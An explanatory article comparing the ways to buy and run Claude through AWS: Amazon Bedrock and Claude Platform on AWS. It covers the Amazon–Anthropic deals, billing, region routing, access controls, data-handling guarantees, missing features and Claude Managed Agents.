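# Claude on AWS: Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS

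## How Claude came to be sold through Amazon Web Services

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents computers, storage and software to other organisations over the internet.

AWS customers can buy Claude in two main ways. One is Amazon Bedrock, a managed service for using AI models from several developers, where AWS runs the Claude models. The other is Claude Platform on AWS, which became generally available on 11 May 2026. Anthropic runs the models and its own developer tools on that platform, while AWS handles sign-in, logging and billing. Customers can also buy Claude directly from Anthropic. These options differ more in who handles the customer's data and whose contract covers it than in the models.

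### What a customer pays for

Developers reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets an answer. An insurer's claims software, for example, might send a customer's letter with an instruction to summarise it and receive the summary a few seconds later. The insurer never holds a copy of the model, and its staff don't have to open a chat window.

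Language models handle text in tokens, and Anthropic charges by the token. Its glossary defines tokens as a model's smallest units, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. In a 2025 edition of the glossary, Anthropic put a Claude token at roughly 3.5 English characters, though this varies by language. At that rate, the insurer's letter would come to about 2,000 tokens if it ran to 7,000 characters.

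Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. A developer trains a model occasionally, but inference happens every time a customer's software calls the API. When AWS announced Bedrock in 2023, it said that most of the time and money in the field still went into training, and predicted that inference would account for most of the cost once companies used the models at scale. Whoever runs inference also has custody of the customer's text, which is on its computers while the model works.

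AWS groups its data centres into regions, and its *Regions and Availability Zones* listed 39 regions in mid-2026. Each region has at least three physically separate sites within 100 km of one another, each with its own power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut at one need not stop the others. Customers choose a region to be close to their users, or because a law or contract requires them to keep data in a particular country.

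According to AWS, a company manages its users, their credentials and their permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An administrator can use IAM to let the claims department's software call a model and to block every other program in the company from doing so. Another service, CloudTrail, records activity in the account. AWS says a security team can use it to find out who or what took an action, when it happened and which resources were involved. CloudTrail keeps 90 days of administrative events for free, and a customer can pay to store records for up to about ten years.

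### Why companies buy through an account they already have

AWS also runs AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell their products. The seller sets the price and terms. AWS adds the charge to the customer's regular AWS bill and pays the seller once the customer has paid. A buyer can pay the listed price or accept a private offer, with a price and licence terms negotiated for that buyer alone.

If the insurer has never dealt with Anthropic, buying Claude directly means taking on a new supplier. Its lawyers must read a contract, its security staff must vet the company, someone must issue and guard new API keys, and the finance department must handle another invoice. None of this is difficult, but each step can take weeks in a large organisation. If the insurer has been an AWS customer for years, it has already done much of this work. AWS advertises that customers of Claude Platform on AWS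 can use their existing credentials and get one audit trail in CloudTrail and one bill. For Marketplace as a whole, it also advertises standard contracts and an easier view of total software spending. The convenience is real, though AWS has an obvious interest in promoting it.

The stronger reason is probably that the customer has already promised money to AWS. Under an AWS spending commitment, a company agrees to spend a set sum with AWS and gets a discount in return. According to NPI, a consultancy, AWS had replaced its custom agreements with a standard Enterprise Discount Program by 2012. Customers committed to a yearly amount, and many prepaid it. About six years later, AWS began renaming the arrangement the Private Pricing Addendum.

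Suppose the insurer has prepaid $10 million for the year but will use only $9 million of other AWS services. If Claude counts toward the commitment, the insurer can spend the remaining million on it. Buying the same amount of Claude directly from Anthropic would cost another million. In 2025, the trade publication CIO Dive described cloud marketplaces as an additional way for enterprises to use up such commitments.

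Not everything sold in AWS Marketplace counts, however. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president responsible for Marketplace, told CIO Dive that from 1 May 2025 outside software would qualify only if it ran entirely on AWS. On the same date AWS began to admit products hosted anywhere, so a Marketplace listing no longer meant that AWS hosted any part of the product. Purchases of Claude through either AWS route do count, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*.

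### From the launch of Bedrock to $8 billion of investment

AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023 as a limited preview, with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon. Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president who wrote AWS's announcement, said customers had trouble finding good models and did not want to manage large clusters of machines to use them. He said they also wanted to adapt models with their own data without losing control of that data. Bedrock offered several developers' models through one AWS service and gave Claude no privileged place among them, so a customer could try Claude for one task and a rival model for the next.

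On 25 September 2023, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) presented the deal as an attempt to catch up, saying that Amazon needed a strong partner in generative AI and Anthropic needed help with the enormous cost of computing. Anthropic agreed to move most of its software to AWS data centres and to train models on chips that Amazon designs. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* named AWS its primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads". Amazon took a minority stake, and Anthropic said its corporate governance would not change. Amazon's own developers could now also build on Claude through Bedrock.

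Three days later Claude became generally available on Bedrock, as Anthropic announced in *Claude on Amazon Bedrock now available to every AWS customer* (2023). Bridgewater Associates, an asset manager and early user, was building an assistant that took basic instructions, wrote Python code, worked through its errors and produced charts, roughly the job of a first- or second-year analyst.

Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2024). It remained a minority investor. AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider. Anthropic said its staff were writing low-level code for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and working with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs it. The two companies then built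 Project Rainier, a computing cluster with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude.

By this time Amazon owned part of Anthropic, was its main supplier of computing and sold its models. But AWS customers could not get the Claude Platform through AWS. The platform is Anthropic's own developer service, which consists of the Claude API, the tools around it and a web console. Bedrock offered Claude models, but AWS ran them and decided when new features arrived. Developers who wanted the tools Anthropic was building for its platform needed an account with Anthropic.

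### The agreement of 20 April 2026

On 20 April 2026, the companies announced a much larger deal in which each would pay the other. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and said it might invest up to $20 billion more. With the earlier $8 billion, that brought its investment to $13 billion, with a possible total of $33 billion. Amazon tied the additional money to "certain commercial milestones", which it did not specify. Anthropic mentioned no conditions in its own announcement.

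Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity (measured by the electrical power it draws), with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026. The commitment covers several generations of Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, with an option on future chips.

The $100 billion commitment averages $10 billion a year over ten years. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had just passed $30 billion. Four months earlier, at the end of 2025, it had been about $9 billion, less than the average annual commitment. Anthropic said it was moving quickly because demand had strained its systems and its consumer plans had been unreliable at peak hours.

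Some of Amazon's investment will presumably return to AWS as payment for computing, but even the full $33 billion, some of which Anthropic received years earlier, is only about a third of Anthropic's spending commitment. The rest has to come from other investors or from Claude's paying customers. The agreement gave Anthropic more ways to reach those customers by adding inference capacity in Asia and Europe and more capacity for Claude in Bedrock, where the companies reported over 100,000 customers.

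It also included the Claude Platform. Anthropic said the full platform would be available within AWS, with no additional credentials or contracts: "Same account, same controls, same billing". Amazon made the same promise in nearly the same terms, and added that customers could keep using their existing access controls and monitoring.

The promise was overstated when it came to contracts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a customer who signs up must accept Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service and Usage Policy, and signing up creates a new Anthropic organisation tied to the AWS account. The customer avoids a separate purchasing process and invoice, but still enters into an agreement with Anthropic. A company that has used Claude only through Bedrock may never have done this, so its lawyers will want to know before a developer accepts the terms.

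It was also unclear whether the service was available yet. Amazon listed the Claude Platform as "available on AWS" in the highlights at the top of its announcement, but wrote further down that customers "will be able to" use it. Anthropic amended its own announcement on 21 April to clarify that the service was "coming soon", and told interested customers to request access from their account team. Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Anthropic's products, checked the official pages a week after the announcement. Its *Claude Platform on AWS Has Been Announced* (2026) reported that the service was still in preview and had no published price. The firm could not yet tell whether customers could connect over a private network, or which company would answer support calls during an outage. Amazon's listing was therefore premature, and guides written in late April describe a product whose terms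 were still largely unknown.

The Claude Platform on AWS became generally available on 11 May 2026, three weeks after the agreement. AWS (2026) described itself as the first cloud provider to offer Anthropic's native platform. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, still recommended Bedrock to companies that need AWS alone to process their data.

### Who runs each route and who sends the bill

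Since then, a developer with an AWS account has had three routes to Claude. Their names are easy to confuse, and AWS Marketplace adds to the confusion by also selling Claude Enterprise, a plan for the Claude chat product, which Anthropic keeps separate from its developer services. According to the AWS user guide, Anthropic operates the Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS provides its sign-in, access control and billing.

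| Route | Who runs it | Who sends the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, through AWS Marketplace |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, as one of its own services |

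## Claude in Amazon Bedrock, the service that AWS runs

When an insurer's claims software sends Claude a letter to summarise through Bedrock, AWS handles every step between the software and the model. It checks who sent the request, chooses where to run it, runs the model and records the call. Anthropic supplies the model, but its staff have no access to the computers that run it, according to the company's developer guide, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

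### The path of one request

The claims software sends its request to an endpoint, a web address that includes the name of an AWS region. Bedrock has two kinds of endpoint, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and a request takes much the same path through either. The request specifies a Claude model and a maximum length for the answer, and includes the instruction and the text of the letter.

The software also has to prove its identity, usually with Signature Version 4 (SigV4). It uses a secret key to calculate a signature for the request, then sends the signature without the key. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. A developer can instead use a Bedrock API key, which the software sends with every request. API keys are simpler to set up, but anyone who copies one can use it. In its guide, Anthropic ranks even short-lived API keys, which expire within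 12 hours, as the least preferred of three methods. It recommends a service role, an identity that an administrator creates and that Bedrock assumes on the developer's behalf.

A request to Claude needs a valid signature, and the identity that signed it needs IAM permission to run the model. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists a different permission for each endpoint, so an administrator who wants to block a team from using Claude has to deny both permissions. Some models have further conditions. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 were open to every Bedrock customer, but Mythos 5.1, which belongs to a line with fewer safeguards against misuse, was open only to verified customers.

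A request enters Bedrock in the region given in the address, but the model may run in another region. Under global routing, AWS can send the request to any available region. Geographic routing keeps it within an area such as the US or the EU, and single-region routing keeps it in the region the customer named. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) presents routing across regions as a way to get more throughput without managing capacity in each region. Keeping a request in one region costs 10% more than global routing.

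The insurer's location limits its routing options. Anthropic's guide lists 27 regions, all with global routing, but only seven allow single-region routing: Tokyo, Melbourne, Stockholm, Ireland, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. An insurer in Frankfurt can keep its requests within the EU area but can't keep them in Frankfurt. The only geographic option listed for London is also the EU, and the only one for central Canada is the US. Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo have only global routing. A company that picks a nearby region to satisfy a data-location rule therefore also has to check the routing.

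The request then reaches Mantle, the inference engine that AWS introduced in December 2025. Both endpoints use it, although only one is named after it. AWS's *Introducing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an engine that shifts capacity between models as demand changes and queues requests at busy times instead of rejecting them. Quotas still apply, and Anthropic's guide gives a default of 2 million input tokens a minute, enough for about 1,000 of the insurer's 2,000-token letters. A customer can ask for up to 5 million without additional approval from Anthropic. This wording implies that Anthropic must approve anything higher, which would give it some say over its largest Bedrock customers even though AWS runs the machines.

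Claude on Bedrock probably runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon said in April 2026 that Bedrock ran most of its inference on Trainium. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, had earlier written on LinkedIn that the chips handled most of Bedrock's token usage, as the trade site The Stack reported in *Matt Garman*. Both statements cover every developer's models and give no separate share for Claude. Since Anthropic uses Trainium on a large scale, Claude may well account for much of Bedrock's Trainium use.

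The answer comes back through the same endpoint, either all at once or in pieces as the model writes it. CloudTrail records the call, and CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, measures the traffic. If the insurer turns on model invocation logging, Bedrock also records the text of each prompt and answer. AWS recommends this in its security guidance, and an investigator could use the log to find out what Claude had told a claims handler. But the log also holds a second copy of policyholders' letters, which the insurer is responsible for protecting.

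### How AWS keeps people away from the prompts

Anthropic can't read the insurer's letter because it can't access the AWS account where the model runs. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS sets up a dedicated account for each model developer and deploys that developer's models there, and the developer can't access it. Requests stay on AWS's network, though AWS's own staff run those accounts.

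AWS usually gives its employees only the access they need for a task, for only as long as they need it, and logs what they do. Anthony Liguori, the lead engineer for Mantle, wrote in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that the engine goes further, with a design AWS calls Zero Operator Access that leaves employees no technical means of reading customer data. They can't log in to the machines because AWS hasn't installed Secure Shell, serial consoles or the other usual tools for doing so. They manage the system through automation and restricted commands that don't expose prompts or answers.

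An employee might still try to install software that copied the data. To prevent this, AWS requires a verified signature on every update before it can run. The machines also produce attestations, which are cryptographically signed measurements of their software, so that AWS can detect changes. The letter is encrypted on its way to Mantle.

AWS took the approach from Nitro, the system beneath its rented servers. AWS acknowledges that when a rare fault appears on those servers, its engineers can't examine the machine directly and may have to reproduce the problem with the customer's help.

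All of this is AWS's description of its own system. Liguori's post doesn't offer customers a way to inspect Mantle's attestations, so the insurer is relying on AWS's word and whatever outside auditors have examined.

It is also unclear whether Zero Operator Access covers older models. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* stated in August 2026 that both endpoints run on Mantle and that all Bedrock models therefore benefit from Zero Operator Access. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* had said only that Opus 4.7 and several newer models used the new infrastructure when called through the older interface. AWS may have moved the older models in between. Customers still running Opus 4.6 may want to ask AWS whether it is covered.

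AWS makes exceptions to Zero Operator Access for some content and some models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may store and review an image if automated checks flag it as apparent child sexual abuse material, and may report it to the authorities. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS normally keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any that automated checks flag. AWS's *Data retention* says that the same retention period and possible review apply to Fable 5.2. A customer must normally accept these terms in its settings before using the models.

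The exception was wider when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Customers then had to agree to let Bedrock share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, and AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. Security analysts at Securosis objected that Bedrock, previously a neutral broker, was now passing data to a model developer. By September, when Fable 5.1 arrived, AWS had assigned the review to Amazon's own personnel. It now says it shares no content with model developers. Articles from June that warn of sharing with Anthropic are therefore out of date, but they record a real change in the terms that Anthropic had requested. The separate accounts don't protect a customer if AWS and the developer agree on an exception.

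### Two endpoints and three kinds of call

Developers originally had two ways to call a model in Bedrock. InvokeModel takes a request in the format chosen by the company that made the model, so code written for Claude needs changes to work with another company's model. Converse has one format for every model that can hold a conversation. AWS's *APIs supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends Converse to customers who want to write their code once and use it with different models.

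Programs written for Anthropic's own API use a third format, Messages. A developer moving such a program to Bedrock could put a Messages request inside an InvokeModel call, but still had to replace the code that sent the request and handled the reply.

AWS built the bedrock-mantle endpoint to remove most of that work. It opened the endpoint to software written for OpenAI's API in December 2025 and added Anthropic's Messages API in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) says that customers can run existing Anthropic or OpenAI applications there "with minimal code changes". Developers keep using Anthropic's software library and change little more than the address, credentials and model name.

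An engineer at Classmethod tried this soon after the Messages endpoint appeared, and *Calling Opus 4.7 from LangChain via Bedrock's Anthropic-compatible endpoint (Mantle)* reported that swapping the address worked. But the endpoint accepted only Opus 4.7, and AWS's documentation didn't mention it yet, so the engineer thought it was too early for production use. The post also connected the change to the partnership that Amazon and OpenAI had announced in February, after which AWS seemed to be adding each model developer's native interface. This compatibility makes it easier for customers who started with Anthropic to move to AWS, and to move back.

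In June 2026 AWS released a new console designed around bedrock-mantle. The *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that on 15 August AWS began recommending bedrock-runtime instead for new applications, including those written for Anthropic's API. Bedrock-runtime also accepts Messages requests, so developers no longer have to choose between Anthropic's format and AWS's own tools. AWS still supports bedrock-mantle and doesn't ask existing users to move.

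| | bedrock-runtime | bedrock-mantle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main ways to call Claude | InvokeModel, Converse, Messages | Messages |
| Guardrails, AWS's content filter | Yes | No |
| Routing across regions | Yes | No, according to AWS |
| Separate projects for tracking each application's usage | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No |
| Price per token | Same | Same |

Anthropic and AWS describe routing on bedrock-mantle differently. Anthropic's guide to the endpoint lists global routing for most current models, while AWS's August comparison marks all cross-region routing as unsupported. AWS runs the service, so its version is safer to plan around. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* is consistent with that version, listing geographic and global routing for the model on bedrock-runtime but only single-region addresses on bedrock-mantle. An insurer that wants to keep Fable 5.1 in one region therefore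 can't apply Guardrails in the same call.

The names are confusing. Anthropic's guide uses "Claude in Amazon Bedrock" for the mantle endpoint alone, and in June Anthropic labelled the InvokeModel and Converse interface "legacy". By November, however, Fable 5.2 was available in Bedrock only through bedrock-runtime, the endpoint that serves this interface. *Build AI agents that scale*, an AWS guide for startups, is also out of date in saying that developers must adapt their code to Converse or InvokeModel to use Claude in Bedrock.

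### What AWS adds to Claude

Guardrails checks prompts and answers against rules the customer sets. The insurer could block certain topics, filter harmful content, look for prompts meant to manipulate the model, and detect personal information such as bank details in a summary. AWS also offers Automated Reasoning checks, which test whether an answer is consistent with a set of formal rules, such as the conditions under which a policy pays out. These checks can catch an answer that contradicts the policy, but only if the formal rules state the policy correctly.

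Since March 2025, an administrator has been able to use IAM to require a particular guardrail on model requests, so developers can't leave it out. But the mantle endpoint doesn't support Guardrails and has its own permission. A company that depends on these filters needs to keep its developers off that endpoint or put an equivalent check in its own software.

Knowledge Bases gives a model access to a company's documents. Claude's training did not include the insurer's internal policy wordings, so the service searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In March 2026 AWS introduced a version in which it manages storage, indexing and search. This version can use a model to split a complicated question into smaller ones and search several times. If a policyholder asks whether flood damage to a rented garage is covered, it might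 look up the flood exclusions first and then the rules on outbuildings.

Bedrock also offers nearly 100 models from different developers, according to AWS's startup guide. With Converse, the insurer can send the same letters to Claude and a rival model under the same AWS account and compare the summaries. If it later drops Claude, it can keep most of its code but may have to rewrite its prompts. AWS warned that even upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 might require changes to prompts and the surrounding software, and switching to another developer's model is likely to require more.

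Building on AWS's additions carries its own risk, because AWS can replace them. In November 2023, AWS launched Bedrock Agents, a tool for automating tasks with several steps. On 30 July 2026, it closed the tool to new customers and pointed them to a newer product, AgentCore. Existing customers can keep using Bedrock Agents.

### Which Claude features are missing

Bedrock supports the core of the Claude API. Developers can use extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, and citations to source documents. Prompt caching avoids processing the same long text from scratch each time, and structured outputs hold an answer to a fixed data format. Feature support changes quickly. In August, AWS wrote in its comparison that bedrock-mantle rejected requests for structured outputs, but by November both endpoints accepted them.

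Most of the missing features are systems that Anthropic runs around the model. In Bedrock, Claude can request a tool, but the customer's program has to run it and send back the result. For example, if Claude needs a weather report to assess a storm claim, it can use Anthropic's web search on Anthropic's own platform, but in Bedrock the insurer has to connect a search service and run the search. AWS offers a ready-made web search on bedrock-mantle, but describes it as part of Responses, the interface modelled on OpenAI's. Anthropic's guide lists web search as unsupported for Claude there.

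The same guide lists several other gaps on bedrock-mantle:

- code execution, which lets Claude run programs in an environment that Anthropic hosts, and web fetch, which retrieves a given page;
- Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work;
- the MCP connector, which links Claude to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard;
- the Files API, which stores a document so that later requests can refer to it;
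- Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents that work through many steps with tools.

Bedrock lacks Anthropic's Message Batches, which processes many requests together, but it has its own batch service, which the insurer could use to summarise a day's letters overnight. A company that only needs summaries may never notice the other missing features. But a team building an agent that searches, runs code and handles files would have to assemble those parts itself, from AWS's tools or its own. Anthropic said in June that Claude features reach Bedrock on AWS's release schedule, so a new feature may not be available there on the day Anthropic announces it.

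### The claim of 100,000 customers

Anthropic and Amazon both cited over 100,000 customers when they announced their agreement on 20 April 2026, but they described the figure differently. Anthropic wrote that over 100,000 customers "now run Claude on Amazon Bedrock". Amazon first gave the figure for customers running Claude "on AWS", then, later on the same page, for "organizations of all sizes" running it on Bedrock.

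The difference between "on AWS" and "on Bedrock" was probably small at the time, because Claude Platform on AWS was not yet generally available. There may still have been some difference, because Amazon also uses Claude in other AWS products, such as Amazon Connect, its call-centre software, and Kiro, its coding tool. A company that uses Connect could be running Claude without ever having opened Bedrock.

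Neither announcement defines "customer". A large company often has dozens of AWS accounts, one for each team or product, and pays for them together. If the insurer used Claude in 40 accounts, counting accounts would give 40 customers, while counting organisations or payers would give one. Counting payers could also understate the number of companies, since one reseller may pay AWS on behalf of many. Amazon's use of "organizations" suggests that it had combined the accounts, but the word could be a loose synonym for "customers".

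The figure also doesn't measure how much these customers use Claude. Neither company gave a minimum level of use or the period the count covers, so a developer who sent one test prompt and a bank that sends millions a day might each be one of the 100,000. Without an earlier count on the same basis, the figure can't show growth either. Elsewhere in its announcement, Amazon used the same round number for customers of its Trainium and Graviton chips. If Amazon counts everyone whose Bedrock requests run on Trainium as a Trainium customer, many of the same companies appear in both totals.

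Amazon reported that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined, and that customers' spending on Bedrock rose 170% from the previous quarter. Both figures cover all the models in Bedrock, so they don't show Claude's share, and neither comes with a starting amount in tokens or dollars.

The 100,000 figure is good evidence that Claude had spread widely among AWS customers by April. It is little help in estimating how much they depended on Claude or what they paid. It also predates Fable 5 and the general release of Claude Platform on AWS, so it is a poor estimate of the number in December.

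### Lyft and Pfizer

Amazon's announcement also gave Lyft as an example. The ride-hailing company uses Claude through Bedrock in a customer service assistant that answers common questions and passes harder ones to a human specialist. Amazon said the assistant had reduced the average time to resolve a request by 87% and was resolving thousands of requests a day.

An 87% reduction would cut a 30-minute average to about four minutes. Amazon didn't say which requests the average covers, what Lyft compared it with, or how Lyft defined a resolved request. If the average covers every request, and those sent to a specialist take as long as before, the assistant must resolve nearly nine in ten almost instantly. The result is much less surprising if the average covers only the requests the assistant handles, because those are the easy ones. Requests might also count as resolved when customers give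 up on the assistant. The figure makes it plausible that Lyft answers routine questions much faster, but it is a poor basis for forecasting another company's results.

Pfizer uses Claude and Bedrock to help scientists search the roughly 20,000 documents that each drug development project generates. The scientists can use a chatbot or voice commands. Amazon said this saves 16,000 hours of searching a year and that infrastructure costs had fallen by 55%.

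At about 2,000 working hours a year, 16,000 hours is the work of eight full-time employees, a useful but small saving for a company of Pfizer's size. Amazon didn't say whether Pfizer had timed its scientists or multiplied an estimated saving per search by the number of searches. It also didn't say which infrastructure had become cheaper, or compared with what. The saving comes from the whole search system, including the work of organising the documents, and Amazon's figures don't separate out Claude's contribution.

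## Claude Platform on AWS, the service that Anthropic runs

With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles the insurer's request only at the gateway, which checks each request and passes it to Anthropic. Anthropic runs the model and the tools around it, and sets each customer's usage limits. The insurer gets nearly everything Anthropic sells directly, and logs in and pays through AWS. But some of the AWS controls its administrators are used to don't apply beyond the gateway.

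### Through the gateway to Anthropic

The claims software sends the letter to an address that includes an AWS region, as it would with Bedrock, such as `aws-external-anthropic.us-west-2.api.aws` for Oregon. The request names a model and a workspace, which groups the files, usage and costs of one team or application. The software signs the request with SigV4, using the insurer's existing AWS credentials. Developers can use an API key instead, but they create it in the AWS console, and the identity behind it needs a separate permission.

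The gateway checks the signature and the caller's IAM permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS 的 IAM 動作*, the Chinese edition of its permissions reference, lists the permission each kind of request requires. Sending a message requires `CreateInference`, for example, and uploading a file requires `CreateFile`. An administrator can grant either permission for a single workspace, so the claims software could send letters to Claude without being able to store documents there. The gateway refuses any kind of request that isn't on the list.

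AWS also supplies ready-made sets of permissions, which the insurer should read before using. `AnthropicInferenceAccess` is the narrowest set that lets a program run a model, but it also lets the program download files and read agents' stored memories in every workspace. If another department used Claude for medical claims, the claims software could read what that department had stored. A custom policy limited to one workspace prevents this.

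The gateway then has to identify the caller to Anthropic without sharing any AWS credentials. It requests an identity token, a short signed statement of who the caller is, from the AWS Security Token Service and forwards the token to Anthropic. AWS leaves this function off by default in every account. The sign-up process tries to turn it on, and an administrator can also do so with one command. In June, Anthropic said that forgetting to turn it on was the most common setup error.

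The caller also needs permission to obtain the token. Anthropic's sample policy from June didn't include the two permissions involved, but Anthropic now warns that requests fail if either is missing. A company that copied the sample should check that its policies include both.

Anthropic runs the model, and the response includes two request IDs. AWS support needs the AWS ID, which also appears in CloudTrail, and Anthropic's support staff need the other ID. In April, Classmethod couldn't tell which company would answer support calls during an outage. Either company might, depending on which side of the gateway failed, so the insurer's software should record both IDs. Classmethod also asked about private networks. Customers can connect to the gateway through PrivateLink, AWS's service for private connections.

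The single audit trail that AWS advertises requires some setup. By default, CloudTrail records administrative actions, such as creating a workspace. Messages to Claude, file uploads and most agent activity are data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns on data event logging and pays extra for it. Without it, an insurer can use CloudTrail to see who created its claims workspace, but not which program sent a particular request.

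### Sign-up and workspaces

An administrator signs up on the service's page in the AWS console. AWS sets up a Marketplace subscription, which takes a few minutes, and sends the administrator to Anthropic's website. The administrator follows an emailed link, enters the company's name, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's terms. This creates an Anthropic organisation, the account that holds the insurer's workspaces and settings.

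Anthropic creates a new organisation even if the insurer already has one. A company that buys Claude directly can't convert its existing organisation or transfer its API keys, workspaces and console settings. It can run both organisations at once, with separate bills, while it gradually moves its software over. The request format stays the same, so a developer coming from the direct Claude API mainly has to change the address and credentials and add the workspace ID.

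Each workspace belongs to one AWS region. A workspace created in Oregon works only through the Oregon address, so an insurer with software in Oregon and Frankfurt would probably create two workspaces, each with its own files and usage records. The region determines where AWS applies the access rules and keeps the logs. The customer uses a separate setting to control where the model runs.

Workspaces can also carry tags, such as the name of a department. According to AWS's *feature support*, administrators can use the tags to write IAM rules and divide up costs. Unusually, tags were out of beta on this service while they were still in beta on the direct Claude API.

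### Console pages that bypass IAM

The Claude Console is Anthropic's website for managing the platform. An employee needs the `AssumeConsole` permission to open it from AWS. Only the full-access set among AWS's five ready-made permission sets includes this permission. In the Console, the employee has either an Admin or a Developer role. Anthropic's account representative assigns the role, and IAM does not affect it.

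Console pages for files, Agent Skills, batches and agents send their requests through the gateway, so IAM rules apply. The pages for usage, cost, rate limits, logs and spending limits get their data directly from Anthropic, so those rules don't apply. If IAM rules bar a developer from a medical claims workspace, the developer can't open its files but may still see how many tokens it used and what they cost. The logs, which only Admins can open, show when each request ran and which model handled it, but not the prompt or the answer.

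The spending page is more sensitive because an Admin can set the monthly limit there. If the limit is too low, requests fail once spending reaches it, until someone raises the limit or the month ends. The page bypasses IAM, so an AWS administrator can't write a rule to prevent this. The insurer should give out the Admin role as carefully as powerful AWS permissions.

Anthropic has closed one gap of this kind. In June, the workspaces page bypassed IAM, but employees could only view it. Admins can now create, rename and archive workspaces there, and these changes go through the gateway. The exception is a workspace's spending limit.

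### What customers gain over Bedrock

Claude Platform on AWS includes the Anthropic-run tools that Bedrock lacks, and an application can combine them. For an insurance claim over storm damage, Claude could look up the weather with Anthropic's web search and compare the damage with the policy wording stored through the Files API.

Claude could also write a program that totals the repair estimates and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic hosts. It can then use Anthropic's ready-made Agent Skills to produce the result as an Excel, Word, PowerPoint or PDF file.

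Customers also get many of Anthropic's features while they are still in beta. One, called message threads, keeps a conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the customer's software sends only the new messages each time. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list it on Claude Platform on AWS from its launch on 2 November 2026, but not on Bedrock. Another beta feature reruns a request on a second model if the first refuses it. This could help an insurer whose description of a chemical fire triggers a safety filter by mistake. A developer on Bedrock would have to program the second attempt.

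Bedrock has caught up somewhat. In June, Anthropic's documentation listed the setting that turns on beta features as unsupported in Bedrock, but it now works there for the betas AWS has chosen to support. The Claude Platform's extra features may not justify a new contract for an application that only summarises letters. They matter more to a team building an agent, which would otherwise have to assemble the parts itself.

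### How Claude Managed Agents work

In an agent, Claude outputs a tool call, other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A harness is the software that manages this cycle. Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted harness, and it was still in beta in late 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes four parts:

- an agent, which is a saved set of choices: a model, its instructions and its tools;
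- an environment, which specifies where the tools run;
- a session, which is one run of the agent on a particular task;
- events, which are the messages that pass between the customer's software and the agent.

After a storm, the insurer could start a session and ask the agent to sort 300 claims. Claude might ask to open the first file, and the harness would open it in the sandbox and return the text. Claude might then ask for a weather search or write a script to compare dates. Each result goes back to Claude, which chooses the next step. A claims manager can follow the events as they arrive, send a correction or interrupt the work. The service keeps the history and the files, so the session can pause and resume.

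The insurer could build all this itself with ordinary API calls, but it would then have to maintain the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that this is expensive because harnesses need adjusting to each model's behaviour. The point is fair, though Anthropic has a product to sell. A team that values control over every step may still prefer its own harness, especially if it wants to switch between Claude and other models.

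Customers can also keep the tools on their own computers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes, which run on the customer's infrastructure or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Vercel. It also introduced MCP tunnels, which connect an agent to tool servers inside a private network. AWS customers can use the sandboxes but not the tunnels, so if the insurer's claims database has an MCP server behind a firewall, Claude Platform on AWS can't connect to it unless the insurer exposes the server to the internet.

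A session on AWS can run for up to six hours without a message from the user before it has to stop for reauthentication. Any user message is enough to continue it. Sessions on the direct Claude API have no such limit. An agent that starts on a large batch of claims at 6 p.m. on Friday would stop at midnight unless someone, or a small program, sent it a message.

Anthropic doesn't explain the six-hour limit, but the identity check at the gateway is a likely reason. An AWS identity may lose its permissions at any time, whereas a direct customer's API key can stay valid for months. Sending a message to a session requires an IAM permission, so if the insurer withdraws that permission from everyone, the limit stops a forgotten agent within six hours.

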